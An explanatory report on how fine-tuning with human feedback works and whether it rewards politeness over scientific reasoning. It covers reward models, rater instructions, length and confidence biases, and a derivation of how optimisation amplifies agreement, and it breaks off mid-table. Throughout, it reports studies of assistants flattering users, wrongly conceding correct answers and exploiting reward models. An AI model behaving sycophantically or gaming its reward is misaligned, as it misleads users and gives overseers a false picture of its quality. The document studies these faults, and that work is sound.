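# What fine-tuning with human feedback optimises: politeness, test performance and scientific reasoning

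## How a language model is fine-tuned with feedback

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word or fragment across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they use far less data to adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions in the way they want. The best-known fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The method became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

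### From predicting text to answering questions

A pretrained model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that it may follow a question with a string of similar ones, because text on the internet often follows that pattern. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' replies to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both correctly named George W. Bush, but their replies differed in form. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

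Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write example answers to a range of prompts (the text a user supplies), and the model trains to predict those answers word by word, as it did with web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Far fewer may be enough. Hanada describes a model, LIMA, that learned from 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers. Its makers hypothesised that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that a little fine-tuning lets it use that knowledge. If they are right, fine-tuning will not add much scientific knowledge, though it could still change how a model uses what it knows.

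Training a model to reproduce human text treats an invented fact and an odd choice of synonym alike, as departures from the example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this weakness, which matters for science. A person comparing two answers can treat the invented fact as the worse error, and this was part of the case for using comparisons.

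### Comparisons and the reward model

For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The dataset had about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded from six pairs (for four replies) to 36 (for nine). Researchers ask for rankings rather than marks out of ten because people give marks inconsistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute scores early on and found that raters could not make fine distinctions reliably, while comparisons provided nearly as much information.

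Human judgement is too slow and expensive to score every reply a model writes during training. A reward model takes over that job. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

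P is the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the numbers that the reward model assigns to the two replies. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

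Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. For each pair of responses, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every reply's reward would change no prediction. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set the average reward of their contractors' example answers to zero. A high reward means "better liked than the alternatives". If all the replies a rater sees are wrong, the rater still ranks one of them highest.

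Raters also disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' choices, and the models predicted those raters' preferences with 72% accuracy and other raters' preferences with about 70%. The reward therefore captured preferences that raters shared, but we can't tell from these figures how much those preferences depended on the answers' accuracy and how much on their style.

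### Optimising the reward

In the last stage the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can gain by changing the probability of a reply. No human takes part at this point. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts and replies:

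r(x, y) − (1/β) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt and y is a reply that the model has written to it. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given the same reply. The starting model is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm measures how far the two have drifted apart on that reply, and its average over replies is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. β is the optimisation strength. A larger β shrinks the penalty and lets training push harder towards high reward. (Many RLHF papers, including those of Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang, put β in front of the penalty, where a larger value has the opposite effect.)

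Suppose training has made a reply ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. To justify this increase, the reply needs 2.3 extra points of reward when β = 1, but only 0.23 when β = 10.

Training includes the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those the raters compared. It still scores other kinds of reply, and Hanada notes that a model trained too hard can end up writing nonsense that scores well. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same reply to everything. The value of β affects how strongly training amplifies a small bias in the raters' choices.

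Neither term directly measures truth. Accuracy still affects the result, because raters may have preferred accurate replies, so that r rewards them, and because the penalty keeps the model close to a starting point that already contained a good deal of knowledge. The objective does not include test scores either. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance fall during RLHF on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension. They recovered much of the lost performance by adding a third term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

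Developers have since simplified the procedure. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) explains that the method does this by using a formula for the best solution to the same penalised problem.

### Origins

The method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which looked better. They wanted a way to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a rule. About an hour of these judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019. With 5,000 comparisons they could change the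 style of a text, but their summarising models, trained on 60,000, copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They called these models "smart copiers". Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the full range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the pretrained model GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

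### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks don't need a human rater because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should), or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before with this verifiable reward in place of r. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with large gains in mathematical reasoning and code generation. It also notes that they require a ground truth to check against, which is not available when judging which of two research ideas is more promising.

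RLHF strictly means learning from preferences, but the term is also used loosely for everything that happens after pretraining. The loose usage is confusing here because it also includes training on verifiable rewards, and the two kinds of training have different effects. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability, and verifiable rewards as the newer stage that raises performance wherever a program can check the answer. He treats RLHF as one of several components in current practice. Someone who complains that "RLHF" makes models both ingratiating and good at exams is probably describing the combined effect of both kinds of training.

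### Manner, agreement and correctness

Preference training has a reputation for producing polite models, and people often slide from "polite" to "agreeable" to "wrong". These are three separate properties. Take a question with a false premise: why does a heavy stone fall faster than a light one in a vacuum? (It does not. Without air resistance the two fall together.)

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
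| **Polite** | "It's natural to expect that, since we see it happen in air. In a vacuum, though, both stones fall at the same rate." | "What a good question! Gravity pulls harder on the heavy stone, and with no air in the way it falls faster." |
| **Curt** | "It doesn't. They fall together." | "More mass, more pull." |

Both wrong replies accept the user's false premise, which no correct reply could do. But a reply can also disagree with the user and be wrong, such as a curt "No, the light one falls faster." If the user had asked why the two stones land together, a correct reply would have agreed. Agreement is sycophancy only when the evidence does not support what the user believes.

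A rater who remembers little physics may well choose a polite wrong reply over a curt correct one. The dataset records only the choice, not whether the reason was courtesy, agreement or an explanation that sounded convincing. The reward model has to infer from many such choices which features raters prefer. Although InstructGPT's replies gained higher ratings, the model still sometimes failed to detect a false premise in its instructions.

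*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but apply its norms unevenly across cultures. In situations that call for taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals, leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers and defaulted to Western directness. The review links such defaults to the predominance of English in training data, so preference tuning may not be the main cause.

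### The claim and its tests

This report examines the claim that current fine-tuning serves politeness and test performance, and leaves scientific reasoning untrained or damages it. Scientific reasoning means forming hypotheses, testing them, weighing the evidence and revising beliefs when the evidence goes against them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a strong version of part of this claim, arguing mainly from the philosophy of language and of knowledge that RLHF places the norms of conversation above the norms of evidence and so rewards polite fabrication. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* makes a more modest observation. It lists several safety-minded variants of RLHF and finds that none trains explicitly for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is a real gap, though a quality can improve without direct training.

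A model that pleased people more after fine-tuning without being right more often would support the claim. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 2024 study in which, after RLHF, performance as human evaluators perceived it rose by 9.4 points while a measure of actual performance fell by 1.8. Results on scientific tasks would bear more directly on the claim, especially if the same model became worse at forming or revising hypotheses after fine-tuning. High test scores that did not carry over to open-ended inquiry would also be more direct evidence.

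InstructGPT provides some evidence that fine-tuning can make models more accurate, or better at inquiry, outside the tasks it directly rewards. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from preferences.

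A weakness in scientific reasoning may not come from fine-tuning either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and systems propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints, and 6,749 scientists rated ideas derived from their own papers. Every model proposed null hypotheses (claims that there is no effect or no difference) less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this from journals, which publish few null results. If so, the weakness comes from pretraining. But they tested only chat models, reasoning models and research agents, with no models that had only been pretrained for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the weakness was there before fine-tuning.

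In the same study, the best of three leading public reward models agreed with scientists about which idea was better 49% to 55% of the time, depending on whether the question was novelty, feasibility or likely truth. This is close to chance. Bao and colleagues trained their own reward model on biologists' ratings, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and it reached 62% to 69%. Peer reviewers at conferences agree with one another about 61% of the time, although they are judging whole papers. So a reward model can learn at least some scientific judgement from comparisons made by scientists assessing ideas in their own field.

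## What raters are asked to prefer, and what they prefer in practice

Before raters compare answers, developers tell them what to look for. These instructions are a developer's first chance to ask for courtesy, accuracy or careful reasoning. Raters don't always follow them, and some are much easier to follow than others.

### The instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge whether InstructGPT's replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply was clear, answered the question the user meant to ask and did not ramble. A truthful reply contained no invented information and corrected false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise instead of answering "It's not totally clear". Courtesy came under harmlessness, which required replies to treat people with kindness and respect and to give no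 bad advice.

Contractors had to put helpfulness first when they compared replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The exception in evaluation was when one reply was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. Ouyang and colleagues said that the second ranking reflected what they cared about, but that training on it would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later. The reward model was therefore trained on comparisons in which raters could follow the instructions and still prefer a useful but slightly false reply. Factual questions were also a minority of the prompts. About 46% asked the model to write something, 11% asked for brainstorming and 12% were open questions.

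Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected its data differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held conversations with a model on any topic they liked. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the worker picked the more "helpful and honest" one. (For a separate dataset on harm, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.) The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, though they told them that lying isn't helpful. An expanded set of instructions added that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. It also asked workers to check facts and to distrust statistics and web links, since the model had no internet access and often made them up. One example was a reply about introducing a dog to a cat,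 which claimed that 70% of owners with several pets have trouble with them. The instructions explained that the statistic was invented and the advice wrong.

Workers nevertheless often preferred replies with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, but noted that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to expose. Researchers and workers agreed on which reply was better only about 63% of the time. A rater can tell whether a reply is friendly just by reading it, but has to look something up to check a fact. Instructions to prefer friendly replies and to prefer accurate ones can therefore have very different effects on the data, even when the guidelines give them equal weight.

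The 2022 guidelines are no longer current. OpenAI has since published a Model Spec, and Anthropic a constitution for Claude. Both describe at much greater length how a model should behave, and both treat flattery as a fault. They mainly cover the model's conduct, whereas the 2022 guidelines told contractors how to choose between two replies. A written principle still has to shape example answers or the judgements of a human or AI grader to affect training.

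### Confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how much factual errors count in raters' judgements. It used 900 texts, most of them written by language models, that summarised news, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it by much less.

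Raters may care about factual errors but miss them. They agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Their general impression of a text also affected their judgement of its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a reply to a different prompt. The mismatch made the reply irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked these replies as less factual.

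A second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Compared with this check, crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. With cautious texts they even got the direction wrong. They reported more factual errors than in texts with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. (These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when models were told to be cautious.)

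Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because confident wording made texts seem better or because better texts seemed more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own check is stronger evidence, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts scored equally well. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. These raters tended to trust unsure answers less than they deserved, which matters for scientific reasoning because a careful answer to an open question will often sound unsure.

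### Which features of an answer predict the choice

Assistants can agree with users in content as well as tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. The assistants often backed down when users questioned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the researchers then examined the feedback to see whether it could explain the behaviour.

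They drew 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice from those features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is a weight learned from the data, and σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry model. With these 23 features, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in data not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

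No single feature dominated. The strongest raised a reply's probability of being chosen from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. If, for illustration, agreement and truthfulness each had a weight of 0.24, a reply with both advantages would beat one with neither about 62% of the time. If one reply agreed with the user and the other was true, the weights would cancel and each would win half the time.

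So workers rewarded truth and, separately, agreement with the user. In this dataset the workers wrote the prompts themselves, so a reply that matched the user's view matched the rater's own. However, the regression relies on GPT-4's judgement of which reply was more truthful, so a factual error that GPT-4 missed could not count against a reply. It also treats matching a user's beliefs as one feature, whether or not those beliefs are right.

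Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

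| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the preference also appears in cases where the user was right, where preferring agreement partly means preferring the correct answer. This weakens the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But the figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is large, and it comes from cases in which the user's view needed correcting. Those cases concern morals and relationships, so we should be careful about applying the figure to a user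 with a mistaken theory in chemistry.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, a model could learn from correctly agreeing with them that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with false claims too.

### Choosing the raters

The three datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their raters, so the table can't show that any one kind of rater is better. Developers still have to choose which kind to use, and each has some advantages.

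Crowdworkers can supply a lot of varied data quickly. Bai and colleagues hoped this variety would make up for a lack of careful checking, and selected workers for the quality of their writing and conversation rather than their agreement with researchers. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors more closely, testing among other things whether they ranked replies as the researchers did. They also hired a second group without screening. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time. Screening therefore made little visible difference for general requests. However, agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, because raters can share a mistake.

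Ordinary raters struggle to judge difficult factual matters even when they have no stake in the answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one explaining the mistake and the other convincingly endorsing it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each false reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. It also separates two explanations for sycophancy, that raters are flattered and that they are persuaded. None of these raters was the user who held the misconception, so a reply that endorsed it did not flatter them, and those who chose it had presumably just found it convincing.

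That result supports using experts for technical subjects. Bao and colleagues found that scientists' ratings of research ideas were consistent enough for a reward model to learn from. But experts are scarce, and a physicist has no special authority to judge a wedding speech. Hosking and colleagues suggest training and paying a selected pool of raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgements. Giving ordinary raters a search engine and time to use it would address the weakness that the dead links revealed.

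A separate decision is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the replies. Prompt writers know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often had to guess what a customer meant, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that they may have guessed wrong. But a prompt writer with a mistaken belief is badly placed to judge a reply that corrects it. An independent rater has less reason to resent the correction, though the misconception test shows that independent raters may also lack the knowledge to judge it. The prompt writer seems the better judge for creative and practical requests, but there is a good case for a second opinion on factual ones.

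User votes are cheap and plentiful, and they come from people with real needs, but those people are untrained and have no obligation to check anything. From low to high stakes, the preference for agreeable replies rose from about 8 points to 16 in the Chatbot Arena data, fell from about 13 points to 3 in Anthropic's data, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged replies with values more explicitly in mind, whereas Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the reply they personally prefer. OpenAI has also used votes of this kind, including in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it withdrew for being too flattering.

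### What raters believe about the model

A rater's choice may also depend on what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long route well away from it. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short route. If its driving is mediocre, training it on that preference may cause it to drive off the cliff.

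An earlier model of preferences assumed that raters judge each action by how good it would be if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. The new model assumes they judge it by how good it would be if the agent behaved as they expect. Suppose a risky move leads to a later decision that either gains or loses one point, and a safe move leads to zero. A rater who expects the agent to decide well 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points and prefers it. If the agent actually decides well only 40% of the time, the move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and following the rater's preference makes the agent do worse.

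Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change human raters' beliefs about an agent, and the raters' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. In separate simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results after training. Ideally, raters would have accurate beliefs about what the agent will be able to do.

The theory concerns agents that take a series of actions, and it applies less directly to chatbots. Still, a rater who thinks a model can look things up has more reason to trust its citations. Anthropic tried to correct this belief by telling workers in its instructions that the assistant had no internet access. As models acquire search and other tools, such a warning can become false, and raters who still believed it might mark down real citations.

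### Letting an AI model do the grading

A language model can take the human rater's place. Developers give it a written instruction, two replies and sometimes a few examples, and ask which reply is better. They then train a reward model on its answers, much as they would on human choices. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human ranking, and a report from Anthropic that reward models trained on AI feedback are competitive with those trained on human feedback. An AI grader can also apply a long list of principles to every comparison without fatigue affecting its judgments. But it can invent facts while grading, and its written instructions may contain the bias that developers want to avoid.

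A grading criterion can explicitly include politeness. One instruction from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, its method for training on written principles, told the grader to choose the less harmful of two replies and to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Taken literally, this asks the grader to reward politeness, even though the comparison is supposed to be about harm.

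Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether kindly worded criteria could make a model more sycophantic. From a list of 3,602 values, they used an automated procedure to select 20 likely to mislead an AI grader, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote paired rubrics (lists of grading criteria), one emphasising the value and the other suppressing it, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against them. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised rubrics produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Because the experiment used one small model and values selected to provoke the effect, it shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is in commercial training.

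Instructions to an automatic judge can also help. The reward model behind Claude 2 had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues had it score conversations that opened with an explicit request for truthful answers. When they used the scores to pick the best of many replies, the chosen replies were less sycophantic than those picked without the request. The request involved no new human data, which suggests that the reward model already had some ability to favour truth that the ordinary set-up did not use. A hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth still did much better on the hardest misconceptions.

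### Is "helpful, honest and harmless" too vague?

Anthropic researchers proposed these three words in 2021 as goals for an AI assistant, partly because they were "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that they are too vague to specify good conduct. If developers leave crowdworkers to interpret the words, the workers will apply different standards, and nobody will have decided what the system ought to do. The less harmful of two replies may still be harmful. The word "helpful" doesn't specify who is helped, and speakers of less common languages may get little benefit.

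Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues' criticism of "honest" bears most directly on science. Developers often treat honesty and truthfulness as the same thing, and it is unclear how feedback would produce either. Reward models are partly meant to reduce human checking, which also reduces the chances of catching a false statement. The 2021 definition did include calibration, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that language models can achieve it, because they think it requires introspection that models lack. A simpler obstacle is that raters compare two replies to one question, while calibration can only be judged across many answers.

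The charge of vagueness is only partly fair to the early work. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote Bai and colleagues, who wrote that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. But the same workers also received expanded instructions that covered invented facts, false claims of experience and misplaced confidence in some detail. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution go much further, so critics can no longer say that developers have left these words undefined.

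However, more detailed instructions solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's workers had clear instructions about fabricated links and often chose them anyway. More detail would help a rater who was unsure whether accuracy should outrank friendliness, but it would do much less for one who could not tell that a confident explanation of a chemical reaction was wrong.

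## How a learned reward magnifies small preferences

Raters often have only a slight preference for long, confident or agreeable answers, but models fine-tuned on their feedback can show these tendencies strongly. The reward model may give these features more weight than the raters did, and optimisation may then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

### What reward models pick up besides quality

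Length is the classic example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. In one set, WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions and chose the longer one only 55.7% of the time. But when the researchers used the reward model trained on this set to score groups of eight answers to the same question, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72. RLHF then lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 230.

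To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from improvements among answers of similar length. The figure was 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

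The reward model seems to have learned mainly from the easy examples. It scored the two responses in most comparisons almost equally, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation between length and reward, but the model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

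Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. These raters may favour length. However, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer on average than the length-trained model's answers, so the training must also have changed something other than length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the easiest way for the model to reach the target length was to write more descriptively.

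Those experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and reward models from 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. The oldest still favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, favoured short answers instead, and on school mathematics problems they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

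The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy in ranking it above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such rewards encourages a language model to express less doubt even when it is mistaken, which is bad training for weighing evidence.

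To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model could answer correctly unaided, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, so the user's opinion could outweigh correctness in their scores.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people more directly. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, a mild dislike, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

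The vagueness result matters most for science, because the questions concerned research on language processing, where answers need to be specific. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape penalties in the training data because they are harder to falsify. Formatting was less of a problem, since the reward models' preference for lists was close to people's, as was their preference for sycophancy in this test. However, commercial language models used as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

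Researchers now test for these faults separately. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, distinguishes a bias towards confident language from one concerning hedges, and both from biases concerning length, formatting and sycophancy.

### How optimisation enlarges a gap in reward

A reward model that reproduced raters' preferences perfectly could still lead to a much more sycophantic language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why. They start from the usual RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For each prompt x, this objective has an exact solution:

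π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π* is the optimal model and π₀ the starting one. Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to express the reward as (1/β) · [log(π*/π₀) + log Z]. Substituting that into the objective for any model π gives:

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π*)

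The first term is the same whatever model we choose. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Optimisation therefore reweights the replies that the starting model could already give. It multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results. Now let A equal 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after training is the average of A · e^(βr) over the starting model's replies, divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate leaves:

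change in agreement = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights. Since Z is always positive, agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive.

The same argument applies to traits other than agreement. If A instead marked replies that cite evidence or consider a rival explanation, and those replies tended to earn larger weights, the same training would make them more common. Whether RLHF leads to more flattery therefore depends on which replies the reward favours.

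When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result becomes simpler:

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap)

The starting rate of agreement is p. The mean reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing replies minus the average reward of the correcting ones.

This gap comes from the raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two replies equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that they do. The mean reward gap is the average of these log-odds over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply, so comparisons between two agreeing replies cannot change it.

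The side that wins more often need not have the higher average reward, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correction. So how often raters choose agreement is not quite enough to predict the effect of training.

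The Bradley–Terry model also has to fit the raters' choices reasonably well. Shapira and colleagues show that a measured bias towards agreement still guarantees a positive gap if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors in predicting those choices.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer a reply that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting model endorses the belief in 20% of its replies, and that all replies that endorse it earn the same reward, as do all replies that correct it. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement, initially 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, by 1.5 for each unit of β.

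| Optimisation strength | Agreement if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
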